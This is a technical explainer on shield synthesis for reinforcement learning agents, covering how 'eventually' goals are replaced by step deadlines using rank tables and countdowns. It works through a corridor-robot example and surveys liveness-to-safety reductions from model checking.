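# Replacing "Eventually" with a Deadline in Shield Synthesis

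## Shields and why they cannot enforce "eventually"

A shield checks a decision-making program's actions at runtime and allows only those after which the shield can still guarantee a given specification. Shield synthesis automatically computes a shield from the specification and a model of the program's environment. Researchers first developed it for reactive systems (programs and circuits that respond continuously to inputs) and later applied it to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error.

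Shields are suited to enforcing prohibitions. They cannot directly enforce a requirement to eventually do something, such as reach a destination, so the usual workaround is to require it by a deadline. This changes the requirement, and to understand how much, we need to know how a shield decides what to block.

### The agent, the model and the shield

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. Over many episodes it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, to collect more reward. To learn, it must explore by trying actions whose consequences it does not know. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses the example of a delivery drone that crosses a grid of city blocks while the wind may push it into a building.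 If the drone is penalized for crashing, it learns to crash less, but the penalties do not guarantee that it will avoid crashes, either during training or afterwards.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a shield in one of two places in this loop. A preemptive shield sits before the agent and removes the unsafe actions at every step, and the agent chooses among the rest. A post-posed shield sits after the agent. It passes a safe action on unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one.

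The choice between a preemptive and a post-posed shield is mostly practical. A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. A post-posed shield works even with a finished policy, and the agent doesn't need to know anything about the shield. During training, however, someone has to decide what reward a rejected action earns. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing it or giving it the reward of the action that replaced it, and under either rule the shield has to stay on after training. Both kinds of shield use the same set of safe actions, so any limitation of that set affects both.

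Computing the set requires an environment model, which is a finite, abstract description of the states, the available actions and the ways the environment may respond. The model can be coarse and can leave out the reward, but it must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the shield doesn't need this information.

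### Solving the safety game

The computation treats the agent and the environment as opponents in a safety game, which the agent wins by never entering a forbidden state. In the survey's version, the agent picks an action and the environment then picks any outcome the model allows. The game does not use probabilities, so a rare gust of wind counts as much as a frequent one.

Write post(s, a) for the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s. The algorithm collects losing states backwards from the forbidden ones:

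- L₀ is the set of forbidden states.
- Lᵢ₊₁ is Lᵢ together with every state s in which, for every action a, post(s, a) contains some state of Lᵢ.

The model is finite, so the sets stop growing after finitely many rounds. The remaining states form the winning region W, and in a state s of W the shield allows exactly the actions a for which all of post(s, a) lies in W. The running time is linear in the size of the game graph. In the survey's grid, a drone in one cell next to a building can fly north or east, and the wind may carry it into the wall either way, so that cell joins the losing set in the first round. The next two rounds add cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps.

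Alshiekh and colleagues let the environment move first, by choosing the next observation, and the agent second. This swaps the order of "for every" and "some" in the rule above and changes little else. Their treatment of requirements with memory is more useful. "The valve keeps its setting for three seconds" describes a sequence of tank states, so they translate the specification into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how much of the requirement is still outstanding. They then play the game on pairs of an automaton state and a model state, which gives 602 game states for the tank.

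The resulting shield acts well before the water level becomes unsafe. It prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow with no outflow can add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank may lose 3 litres in the three seconds after the valve closes.

Two guarantees follow. First, an agent that stays in W never reaches a forbidden state, and the shield never leaves it stuck, because the algorithm moves any state with no allowed action to the losing set. Second, the shield blocks no more than it must. For any action it blocks, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that fits both the model and the observations so far, and where that action has a positive probability of leading to a violation whatever the agent does next. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic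 Safety in MDPs* (2026) still characterizes classical shields by this pair of guarantees, that the agent never reaches a bad state and that the shield never blocks an agent that is already safe. Both guarantees depend on the model, so neither holds if the real tank fills faster than the model permits.

### Safety, liveness and finite histories

The backward computation works because a violation of "never enter a forbidden state" happens at a definite step. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) turned this into a general classification of properties. It treats a property as the set of infinite sequences of states that satisfy it.

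A property P is a safety property if every sequence that violates P has a finite prefix that no continuation can make satisfy P. For example, "the drone never crashes" is a safety property, because once the drone has crashed, nothing it does afterwards can make the property true. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some continuation β such that α followed by β satisfies P. "The package eventually arrives" is a liveness property, because any finite flight can be extended with a sequence in which the package arrives, so no finite flight record can show that the property is violated.

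The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the trivial one that every sequence satisfies, but many requirements combine the two kinds. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Reach the destination, with no crash before then" combines the safety property of not crashing before arrival with the liveness property of eventually arriving.

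Specifications of this sort usually come in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. Three of its operators matter here.

| Formula | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p holds at every step ("always") | G (level < 100): the tank never overflows |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step ("eventually") | F delivered: the package arrives at some point |
| GF p | from every step on, p holds again at some point ("infinitely often") | GF granted: a controller that shares out a resource keeps granting it |

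F delivered and GF granted are both liveness properties. A single delivery permanently satisfies F delivered, but no finite number of grants is enough to satisfy GF granted. Despite its leading G, GF granted is not a safety property, because a finite history with a long stretch of no grants can still continue with infinitely many.

A system can satisfy a safety requirement by doing nothing. Lamport's *Liveness* gives the example of mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never be in their critical sections (the parts of their code that need exclusive access) at the same time. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section satisfies this rule. Similarly, a drone that never takes off will never fly into a building. Anyone who deploys a shielded agent therefore has reason to want some guarantee of progress as well.

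### The postponement argument

Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) explain in *Shield synthesis* why their method does not just add "eventually" to the properties it enforces. Their shields correct the outputs of hardware controllers under a rule of minimum deviation, which allows a shield to change an output only if that output is wrong. An output is wrong if the environment can force a violation once that output has gone through.

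Suppose the specification is F goal, and the agent picks an action that brings it no closer to the goal. If the agent can still force the goal from the resulting state, a violation is still avoidable, so the action is not wrong and the shield must allow it. The same reasoning applies each time the agent delays in this way. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that, in practice, the shield would never enforce the property.

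A two-state model illustrates the problem. In the first state, the agent can either wait, which keeps it there, or go, which takes it to the goal. Each wait is harmless because the agent can still go afterwards, but a run in which it waits forever violates F goal.

In a safety game, an agent wins if it stays forever in W, the region from which it can win, because a run avoids the forbidden states if all its finite prefixes do. With an "eventually" objective, the agent can stay in W forever and still lose.

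The same difficulty arises when comparing how permissive shields are. One shield is more permissive than another if it allows everything the other allows, and more. Ehlers (2019), in *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*, states that beyond safety no maximally permissive strategy exists for the shield. In the two-state model, a shield could force the agent to go after ten waits. A shield that allows eleven waits is more permissive and still guarantees arrival, and the same is true of each further increase in the limit. A shield that allows every finite number of waits can never force the agent to go, so it also allows the agent to wait forever.

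This result is weaker than the general claim that shields cannot enforce liveness. It rules out only a shield that both enforces liveness and waits until intervention is unavoidable. A shield that doesn't wait can enforce liveness, but the survey by Koenighofer and colleagues points out that any intervention may then be premature, because the agent might have reached the goal unaided a little later. Some designs accept this drawback. For example, *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) enforces unbounded liveness by shifting the agent's action probabilities towards the goal.

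### Keeping the goal reachable

Minimum deviation still allows a safety shield to intervene on behalf of a goal in one way, by keeping the agent out of any state from which the goal is unreachable. The definition of liveness covers all sequences of states, including physically impossible ones, but in a particular model some histories rule out reaching the goal. The survey gives the example of a drone that drains its battery before reaching its destination. The drone will not arrive, even though one can write down a sequence of states in which it does.

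To build such a shield, one computes the region from which the agent can force the goal without meeting a forbidden state, and allows only actions that keep the agent inside it until it arrives. The shield enforces that the goal stays reachable, meaning that in every state the agent visits before arrival, it still has a strategy that gets there. The agent violates this condition at a definite step, when it leaves the region, so within the model the condition is a safety requirement.

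*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that see only part of the state and must avoid one set of states while reaching another with probability one. In one example environment, a region contains no bad states but has no path to the goal. A shield that only avoids bad states lets the agent enter this region, and an agent that rarely receives a reward may take a long time to learn that the region is worthless. A shield for the combined specification keeps the agent out from the start.

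What it leaves open is whether the agent ever arrives. Carr and colleagues state that a shield itself "cannot force an agent to visit reach states", and *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) repeats the limitation. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same result for goals of the GF kind: their shield keeps the goals achievable from every visited state but does not enforce them. Supervisory control theory, an older branch of engineering that also restricts a system by disabling some of its events, has separate words for the two conditions. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) calls a system non-blocking if it can always still reach one of a set of marked states, and reserves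 liveness for the guarantee that it will keep returning to them. (Non-blocking is weaker than the condition above, as it asks only that some path exists and not that the agent can force it.)

The idle agent in the two-state model passes all of these tests, even though it never takes the one step that would reach its goal.

An assumption about the agent can supply the missing guarantee. Carr and colleagues call a policy fair if, in any state it visits infinitely often, it also takes every allowed action infinitely often, and they prove that under their shield every fair policy reaches the goal with probability one. An agent that picks each allowed action with some positive probability is fair. But the theorem gives no upper bound on the number of steps. Suppose the agent in the two-state model prefers to wait and goes only through random exploration, with a 1 per cent chance at each step.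 It needs 100 steps on average, and the chance that it is still waiting after 500 is about 0.7 per cent and never falls to zero, however long it runs. If the operator switches exploration off after training, the policy always waits, so it is no longer fair and the theorem no longer applies. The assumption is therefore most natural during training and may fail in deployment, where progress usually matters more.

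The other option is to add a deadline to the requirement. Lamport considers the complaint that knowing a program eventually terminates is useless if it might run for a billion years first. He observes that "it terminates in less than a billion years" is a safety property, since the first billion years of the execution are enough to check it. The survey also classifies "the UAV must reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property. If the agent must reach the goal within k steps and fails to, the violation is detectable after k steps, and nothing the agent does later can repair it. The backward computation can therefore treat a missed deadline as another forbidden state.

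## Turning a goal into a deadline, step by step

A deadline shield is synthesized for "reach the goal within k steps" together with the ordinary safety requirements. "Within k steps" means that at least one of the states s₀, s₁, …, sₖ is a goal state, where s₀ is the state in which the clock starts. Building the shield needs no new theory. An automaton keeps track of the requirement, as with the water tank's valve rule, and Koenighofer and colleagues note that standard constructions combine this automaton with the environment model.

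A deadline in minutes first has to become a number of steps. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) studies the probability of reaching a target in time without first entering a forbidden set. It divides the allowed time by the length of one step and rounds down. If a drone chooses an action every 7 seconds, a 30-minute deadline becomes k = 257 steps, and the last step ends one second before the deadline.

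### The deadline automaton

The automaton records how many steps are left. It has k+1 counting states, written cₖ down to c₀, one satisfied state and one error state. It starts in cₖ and reads the states of the run one at a time, by these rules:

- In any counting state, a goal state moves the automaton to the satisfied state.
- In cₙ with n above 0, any other state moves it to cₙ₋₁.
- In c₀, any other state moves it to the error state.
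- The automaton never leaves the satisfied state or the error state.

For k = 2, a run that misses the goal in s₀, s₁ and s₂ takes the automaton from c₂ through c₁ and c₀ to the error state. The total is k+3 states. Könighofer and colleagues put such bounds on "eventually" requirements in early experiments with hardware shields, and their automata for "eventually p" have 3 states for a bound of 0 and 259 for a bound of 256. (The letter k in their work stands for something else, the recovery bound, which limits how long a shield may deviate after an error.)

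### The game on the product

The next step pairs every state of the environment model with every state of the automaton. The pair (s, n) means that the model is in state s and the automaton is in cₙ, with n steps remaining. If s is not a goal state and n > 0, the agent picks an action a, the environment picks a state s′ from post(s, a), and the game continues from (s′, n−1). If s is a goal state, the automaton moves to its satisfied state and the deadline no longer applies. A pair is forbidden if its model state is forbidden or its automaton state is the error state. Solving this safety game as before gives the shield.

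Reaching the goal ends the deadline, but the other safety requirements still apply, which limits the usable goal states. If the delivery address were the cell in the survey's grid from which the wind can force a crash, the drone could arrive on time and hit the wall on the next step. Only goal states inside W, the winning region for the ordinary safety requirements alone, are therefore usable. If no goal state lies in W, no deadline is realizable, meaning no agent strategy satisfies the specification against every behaviour of the environment.

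Some tasks end on arrival, for instance when the drone lands and switches off. A designer can model this by making the goal states absorbing, so that the system stays in them once it enters. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* makes both the target and the forbidden set absorbing and adds the remaining time to the state, which is the same product in a probabilistic setting. An absorbing goal state is in W as long as it is not forbidden.

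### Ranks in place of the product

Nobody has to build the product to obtain this shield. All its pairs with the same model state s differ only in the time left, and more time never hurts the agent, because a strategy that arrives within n steps also arrives within n+1. For each s there is therefore a smallest n for which the agent wins, or none at all. This number is the rank of s, the smallest number of steps within which the agent can force the goal against the worst environment. One computation on the model finds all the ranks:

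- R₀ is the set of goal states that lie in W.
- Rᵢ₊₁ is Rᵢ together with every state s of W that has some action a for which all of post(s, a) lies in Rᵢ.

The rank of s is the first i for which s is in Rᵢ, and it is infinite if s never enters any of these sets. An equivalent definition gives rank 0 to the states of R₀, and to every other state of W

rank(s) = 1 + minₐ max rank(s′),

where the minimum runs over the actions a and the maximum over the states s′ in post(s, a). States outside W have infinite rank, so a plan that reaches the goal quickly by risking a crash never lowers a rank.

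*Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition of rank for games with a goal to reach. Its graphs have separate positions for the two players, and each player's move counts as one step. Here, one step is an action together with the environment's response, so in a game where the players strictly alternate, ranks under the standard definition are twice as large. Anyone using ranks from an existing game solver should check which convention it uses before comparing them with a deadline.

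The agent can win from (s, n) exactly when rank(s) ≤ n. We prove this by induction on n. With no steps left, the agent wins only if it is already in a goal state in W, and those are the states of rank 0. Now suppose the claim holds for n. With n+1 steps left, an agent that is not yet in such a goal state needs an action after which it can still win with n steps left, whatever the environment does. By the induction hypothesis, every possible successor under that action must have rank at most n. Such an action exists exactly when rank(s) ≤ n+1.

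The shield's rule for an agent that has not yet reached the goal follows directly:

In state s with n steps left, allow action a if and only if every s′ in post(s, a) has rank(s′) ≤ n−1.

After arrival, the shield returns to the ordinary rule, which allows action a if all of post(s, a) lies in W. At runtime the shield needs only the table of ranks and a countdown. The same table works for every k, because changing the deadline changes only the countdown's starting value.

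Slack is the number of steps left minus the rank of the current state. It measures how much time the agent can still waste. When the agent moves from s to s′, the time left falls by 1 and the rank changes, so

new slack = old slack − 1 + rank(s) − rank(s′).

An action is allowed if the slack stays at 0 or above for every possible outcome. While the slack is not negative, at least one action is always allowed, because an action that attains the minimum in the rank formula lowers the rank by at least 1 whatever the outcome, which makes up for the step it takes.

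In the earlier model where an agent either waits or goes, the waiting state has rank 1. The agent may therefore wait as long as at least two steps are left. With a deadline of k = 11, it can wait ten times and then must go.

A shield that only keeps the goal reachable allows every action whose possible successors all have finite rank, while a deadline shield compares those ranks with the time left before the deadline.

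### A robot in a corridor

A robot moves along a corridor with cells 1 to 4 and a dock at position 0. Its goal is to reach the dock. At each step it moves one cell toward the dock, stays where it is, or moves one cell away, except in cell 4, where a wall prevents it from moving away. A person in the corridor may block a move toward the dock, which leaves the robot in its cell, but never blocks twice in a row. Nothing in the corridor is dangerous, so W contains every state.

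The person's options depend on the previous step, so the model needs a flag as well as the cell. The flag is set when a move fails, and while it is set, the next move toward the dock is certain to succeed. A successful move, a stay or a move away clears the flag, and the person can then block again.

The ranks build up outward from the dock. In cell 1 just after a block, the robot is certain to reach the dock in one step, so the rank is 1. In cell 1 with the flag clear, a move toward the dock either succeeds or leaves the robot in cell 1 with the flag set. The worse outcome has rank 1, so the rank is 1 + 1 = 2. In cell 2 just after a block, the next move is certain to reach cell 1 with the flag clear, so the rank is 1 + 2 = 3. In cell 2 with the flag clear, the worse outcome is a block, so the rank is 1 + 3 = 4. The pattern continues, so cell d has rank 2d with the flag clear and 2d−1 just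 after a block. In the worst case the robot needs two steps per cell, and just after a block it has already used one of them.

Suppose the robot starts in cell 4 with the flag clear, so its rank is 8.

The specification is unrealizable with k = 7 because the person can prevent the robot from arriving before step 8 by blocking every second step, beginning with the first.

With k = 8 the slack is 0, so the shield forces a move toward the dock at the first step. Staying would leave the rank at 8 with only 7 steps left. A move toward the dock lowers the rank to 6 if it succeeds and to 7 if the person blocks it, and neither exceeds the 7 steps left.

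With k = 12 the robot starts with a slack of 4. How quickly it can use this up depends on the flag:

| What happens in the step | Change in slack, flag clear | Change in slack, just after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Move toward the dock succeeds | +1 | 0 |
| Person blocks the move | 0 | cannot happen |
| Robot stays | −1 | −2 |
| Robot moves away | −3 | −4 |

Moving away from the dock lowers the slack by 3 when the flag is clear, because it uses one step and adds a cell that may take two steps to recover. Staying put just after a block lowers it by 2, because the robot loses a step and gives up a move that was certain to succeed. A move toward the dock never lowers the slack, so the shield always allows it.

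The following run has k = 12. The agent has not learned to head for the dock and often picks something else.

| Steps left | Cell | Just blocked? | Rank | Slack | Allowed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | no | 8 | 4 | toward, stay | stays |
| 11 | 4 | no | 8 | 3 | toward, stay | moves toward the dock |
| 10 | 3 | no | 6 | 4 | toward, stay, away | moves away |
| 9 | 4 | no | 8 | 1 | toward, stay | tries to move toward the dock, blocked |
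| 8 | 4 | yes | 7 | 1 | toward | moves toward the dock |
| 7 | 3 | no | 6 | 1 | toward, stay | stays |
| 6 | 3 | no | 6 | 0 | toward | tries to move toward the dock, blocked |
| 5 | 3 | yes | 5 | 0 | toward | moves toward the dock |
| 4 | 2 | no | 4 | 0 | toward | moves toward the dock |
| 3 | 1 | no | 2 | 1 | toward, stay | stays |
| 2 | 1 | no | 2 | 0 | toward | tries to move toward the dock, blocked |
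| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | toward | moves toward the dock |
| 0 | dock | no | 0 | 0 | | arrived |

The robot arrives at the last possible moment. It started with a slack of 4 and gained 2 from the two moves that the person could have blocked but didn't. It lost 3 by moving away and 3 by staying. With 8 steps left, it still has a slack of 1, but the shield forbids it to stay because staying at that point would reduce the slack by 2.

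The robot is in cell 3 with the flag clear on three occasions, with 10, 7 and 6 steps left, and the allowed actions are different each time. It may move away on one occasion and may not even stay on another, but an agent that observes only its cell and the flag cannot distinguish them. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the learner can take the shield's internal state as an input along with the environment state. For a deadline shield, this internal state is the countdown. A post-posed shield can enforce the deadline without giving the agent the countdown, but the agent then sees the shield overrule the same choice on some occasions and not on others.

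The guarantee also depends on the person behaving as modelled. Suppose the robot is in cell 3 with 5 steps left, just after a block, and the person blocks again. Four steps remain but the rank is still 5, so the rule allows no action. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, this sends the game to a state that counts as won for the agent, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. From then on the shield may allow any action. A designer who prefers a late arrival to none can add a fallback that permits only the actions with the lowest worst-case rank. If the second block happens while the robot has slack, it uses 1 unit of slack and the guarantee still holds.

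### Requests with deadlines

Many requirements have goals that recur. Under a response requirement, a grant must follow every request. For example, a robot must return to the dock whenever an operator calls it. With a deadline, the grant must come within k steps of each request.

The clock now starts when a request arrives and stops at the grant. *Optimal Strategy Synthesis for Request-Response Games* (Horn, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) defines a waiting time that can serve as this clock. It is 0 while no request is open. A state with a request and no grant sets it to 1, every further state without a grant adds 1, and a grant resets it to 0. A grant in the same state as the request answers it at once, so the clock never starts. Because the state with the request already counts as 1, the agent grants every request within k steps exactly when the waiting time never exceeds k. A violation can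 be detected as soon as the waiting time reaches k+1, so the deadline is a safety property.

Horn and colleagues ignore any further requests that arrive while one is open. Meeting the first request's deadline also meets the later ones, provided that one grant answers all open requests. Suppose the operator calls at step 10 and again at step 13, with k = 12. The deadlines are steps 22 and 25. A return to the dock by step 22 meets both, so the shield needs to time only the oldest open call.

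A single timer is not enough if each grant answers only one request. A robot that carries one parcel per trip may deliver the first on time, which would reset the timer to 0 even though the second order is still open and already several steps old. The shield must therefore record the age of every open order.

When there are several kinds of request, each also needs its own timer, and the shortcut through ranks no longer works. One game that Horn and colleagues describe has two kinds of request, and the agent can answer at most one of them each time it reaches a certain position. It can answer either request alone at its next visit, but if both are open, one has to wait for a later visit. The two separate ranks therefore underestimate the wait, so the shield's designer has to solve the game on the product of the model with both timers.

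Even with one kind of request, a response requirement can restrict the agent before any request arrives. Suppose the operator may call the robot at any moment and k = 6. In cell 4 the rank is 8, or 7 just after a block, so the shield could not guarantee a response in time if a call arrived there. It must therefore keep the robot out of cell 4 even when no call is open.

The condition on goal states becomes stricter in the same way. After a grant, the agent must be able to answer the next request in time, and the one after that. The computation is a loop:

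1. Start with W as the set of states in which the agent may be while no request is open.
2. Compute ranks toward the grant states in this set.
3. Forbid request states with a rank above k to an agent that has no request open, and solve the safety game again for the states from which it can avoid them.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the smaller set until nothing changes.

In the corridor, the first pass removes cell 4 and the second pass removes nothing. If the loop removes the initial state, the response requirement is unrealizable for this k.

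### Recurring goals with deadlines

A recurring goal is one the agent must reach infinitely often, such as GF docked for a robot that must recharge repeatedly. Horn and colleagues point out that such a goal is a special case of a response requirement, in which every state outside the goal is a request and every goal state is a grant.

The deadline version demands that no more than k steps pass between one visit and the next. The automaton for it resets its countdown to k on each visit. It needs no satisfied state, since no visit settles the requirement for good. (A timer of the request kind starts one step later, in the first state outside the goal, so a gap of k steps between visits corresponds to a response deadline of k−1.)

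Suppose the corridor robot may leave the dock again after each visit but must return within k = 12 steps. At the dock, its rank is 0 and its slack is 12. Each move away from the dock reduces the slack by 3, so the robot can go straight to cell 4, where it has 8 steps left, a rank of 8 and no slack. It must then head back. With k = 11, it can go only as far as cell 3, because at cell 4 it would have 7 steps left for a return that may take 8. If the robot could not wait at the dock, the smallest realizable k would be 3, which allows one step out to cell 1 and up to two steps back.

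### Counting down and looking ahead

A deadline of 12 steps is easy to confuse with a shield that looks 12 steps ahead. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, built a look-ahead shield for video games whose rules are hidden inside an emulator. Before each action, the shield checks every continuation up to a fixed number of steps. It then picks the action that the agent scores highest among those whose continuations are all safe. Looking 3 steps ahead was enough to fix every violated property they considered simple, such as not letting a gun overheat in Assault. A short look-ahead cannot help in Bowling, where a ball may miss all the pins hundreds of frames after the throw.

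The bound in such a shield limits how far it searches for danger. It doesn't require the player to reach a goal, so a player who avoids every danger but never scores would always pass the check.

A look-ahead window also restarts at every step, while a deadline gets closer. Koenighofer and colleagues give an example of how this affects a shield that limits the probability of an accident. The risk of reaching a bad state within 4 steps must not exceed 0.1, and a policy meets this limit if it takes a certain risky action at most once. The shield allows an action if the agent could keep the risk low from then on. It therefore allows the risky action at the first step, since the agent could be careful afterwards, and allows it again at the second step for the same reason. An agent that takes the risky action every time exceeds the limit, even though the shield allowed each step.

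The same mistake is possible with a goal. Suppose a shield for the corridor allows every action that leaves the robot able to reach the dock within 12 steps of the next state. No rank in the corridor is above 8, so the shield never blocks an action, and the robot can stay in cell 4 forever. The deadline shield with k = 12 lets the robot stay there four times and blocks the fifth, because by then only 8 steps remain.

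## General methods for reducing liveness to safety

The deadline countdown is one of several ways to turn a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. Some of the others come from model checking, which automatically decides whether every run of a system satisfies a property. The fastest model-checking algorithms handle only safety properties, so researchers looked for ways to express liveness properties as safety properties. Others come from the theory of infinite games, where safety games are the easiest to solve. Most of these methods add memory to the model and treat one event in the enlarged model as an error. A method that is exact for model checking can fail for shielding, because a model checker examines a finished system, while a shield restricts an agent that still has choices to make.

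*Down the Borel Hierarchy* (Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann, 2012) gives two conditions under which the replacement works in a game. Let L be a set of finite histories that a finite automaton can recognize, and let the safety game forbid the agent from leaving L.

- Every infinite run whose finite prefixes all lie in L must satisfy the original requirement.
- From every state in which the agent can win the original game, it must have a strategy that never leaves L.

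If both hold, the agent can win the safety game from exactly the states where it can win the original one.

A deadline of N steps passes this test on a finite model with N non-goal states. Meeting the deadline implies reaching the goal. Wherever the agent can force the goal, it can do so within N steps, because every rank from 1 up to the largest finite one belongs to at least one non-goal state, so no finite rank exceeds N. The reduction preserves the states from which the agent can succeed, but neither condition requires L to contain every successful run, and the deadline excludes some. An agent that arrives after N+1 steps satisfies "eventually reach the goal" but loses the safety game.

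### Loop detection in verification

*Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) uses the fact that, in a finite system, a run that never reaches the goal must eventually repeat a state. Repeating the loop between the two occurrences forever gives another run that never reaches the goal, so a checker only needs to search for lassos, which are paths that lead into a loop.

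The first method, a step counter, is only for illustration. It counts up to the number of states in the model, and the checker then tests whether the goal has occurred. The counter amounts to a deadline and gives the right answer, but the search has to run through as many steps as there are states, even when every loop in the system is short.

Loop detection stops as soon as a loop closes. The enlarged model may copy its current state into a spare set of variables, once, at any moment. Since a model checker explores every possible course of events, it covers every moment at which the copying could happen. A flag records whether the goal has occurred. The error is a return to the copied state while the flag is still off. (For a recurring goal, the flag must ignore any goal before the copying, because only the goals inside the loop repeat.)

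The method is exact for finite systems and does not require choosing a bound. If some run never reaches the goal, it repeats a state, and the checker finds the error when it tries copying that state at its first occurrence. Conversely, if the checker finds the error, the system can return to a state without having met the goal, and repeating that loop forever gives a real run that violates the requirement.

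The translation needs more memory because a model with |S| states grows to 2·|S|·(|S|+1), so 1,000 states become about two million. Biere and colleagues tried the method on the part of the FireWire bus standard in which connected devices elect a leader. For the smallest correct configuration, the safety version needed 24 search iterations, compared with 74 for the ordinary liveness algorithm. Each iteration required more computation, though, and across the correct configurations the safety version took up to six times as long. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking to Find Shortest Counterexamples* (Schuppan, 2006) extends the translation to every property that an automaton on infinite sequences can express, and to some systems with infinitely many states.

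### Why loop detection fails in a game

Suppose a designer runs the safety game computation on the model with the spare copy. There are three non-goal states, A, B and C, and one goal state. From each non-goal state, the agent can move to either of the other two or to the goal. The environment decides when to copy, because the agent has to avoid the error no matter when the copy is made.

If the environment copies A just before the agent leaves it, the agent then alternates between B and C forever. It never returns to A, so the error never occurs, but it never reaches the goal either. If the environment waits and copies B instead, the agent alternates between A and C. The agent therefore wins this safety game from every state without having to reach the goal, and the resulting shield blocks only the move back to the copied state. Letting the agent decide when to copy would be worse, because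 it would never copy.

In verification, the run does not depend on which state is copied. The run that alternates between B and C repeats both, so copying either one reveals the loop. In the game, however, the agent sees which state the environment copied and plans the rest of the run accordingly.

One repair is to hide the copy from the agent. The agent must then avoid repeating any state before the goal, since any state it repeats might be the copied one. The requirement becomes "visit no non-goal state twice before reaching the goal", which satisfies both conditions. There are only N non-goal states, so the agent must reach the goal within N steps. Wherever the agent can force a visit to the goal, it can also meet this requirement by always choosing an action that lowers its rank.

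The repaired rule thus implies a deadline of at most N, and it is stricter than that deadline. In the corridor, N = 8, because each of the four cells counts twice, once with the flag clear and once just after a block. A robot that starts in cell 4 with the flag clear may not stay there, because staying repeats the state. Once it reaches cell 3, moving back to cell 4 would repeat a state. After a block, staying would clear the flag and so repeat the state before the block. So the robot must move toward the dock at every step. A deadline shield with k = 8 is more lenient, because each move that the person could have blocked but didn't gives the robot a unit of slack.

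Banning repeated states also takes more memory than a deadline. To enforce the ban directly, a shield would have to remember the set of states visited so far, and there are 2^N such sets, while a countdown from N has N+1 values. The deadline N is the better choice for a designer considering such a ban.

Loop detection is still useful once a shield exists. If a trained agent follows a fixed policy with finite memory, the policy, the shield and the environment model together form a system in which only the environment has choices. Loop detection can then determine exactly whether the agent always arrives. If it doesn't, the lasso shows where the agent gets stuck.

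### Counting events instead of steps

Some requirements limit how often something happens without limiting when. Suppose the robot must eventually stay at its dock forever, and someone may push it into cell 1 once, at an unpredictable moment. There is no fixed step by which the robot is certain to have settled, because the push may come later. But after the push it needs at most two steps to return, so a robot that starts at the dock and stays there whenever it can is away for at most two states in the whole run.

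Claessen and Sörensson, in *A Liveness Checking Algorithm that Counts*, base a model checking method called k-liveness on this observation. They consider requirements of the form FG q, which means that from some point on q always holds. A standard translation turns any question in linear temporal logic into this form. The method counts the states in which q is false and treats a count above k as an error. Here k limits the number of such states and is not the deadline.

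A sufficient limit always exists if FG q is true of a finite system. If a run contained more states with q false than the system has states, it would visit one of them twice. Repeating the loop between the two visits would make q false infinitely often, contradicting FG q. The algorithm therefore starts with a limit of 0 and uses a safety checker to test whether any run exceeds it. If one does, the algorithm raises the limit by 1 and tries again. Claessen and Sörensson found that the limit needed was often very small on hardware benchmarks.

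If the property is false, no limit suffices, so the search never ends. Claessen and Sörensson therefore recommend running a separate search for counterexamples alongside it. In *Increasing Confidence in Liveness Model Checking Results with Proofs*, Kuismin and Heljanko use a binary counter and treat its overflow as the error, so each extra bit doubles the limit. They want a proof that a small independent program can check, for uses such as control systems in nuclear plants.

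Later checkers combine counting with a search for loops. *k-FAIR = k-LIVENESS + FAIR* (Ivrii, Nevo and Baumgartner) joins k-liveness to FAIR, an algorithm that looks for a path to a violating state and then a path back. *Avoiding the Shoals* (Xia, Cimatti and colleagues, 2024) drops the global limit. Its algorithm, rlive, finds a reachable state in which q is false, then another one reachable from there, and so on. If the same state turns up twice, rlive has found a loop and the property is false. If it can reach no further state with q false, the safety checker returns a set of states that the system can never leave and in which q always holds. rlive excludes this set, called a shoal, from the rest of the search. Within the same time and memory limits, rlive solved more benchmark problems than FAIR, k-liveness or their combination.

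These arguments require the system to be finite. A program that reads an arbitrary whole number and counts down to zero always stops, but no single limit covers all its runs. *Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2025) extends the algorithm with well-founded relations, which are orderings in which nothing can descend forever. These relations are used to prove that each run has finitely many violations, without requiring a limit common to all runs.

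### Bounded synthesis

Unlike loop detection, counting works in games as well as in verification. The agent can see the counter too, but avoiding one particular state doesn't help it because the counter records every violation. Schewe and Finkbeiner introduced this approach as bounded synthesis. *Symbolic Bounded Synthesis* (Ehlers, 2010) summarizes it as limiting the number of visits to certain automaton states and then solving a safety game.

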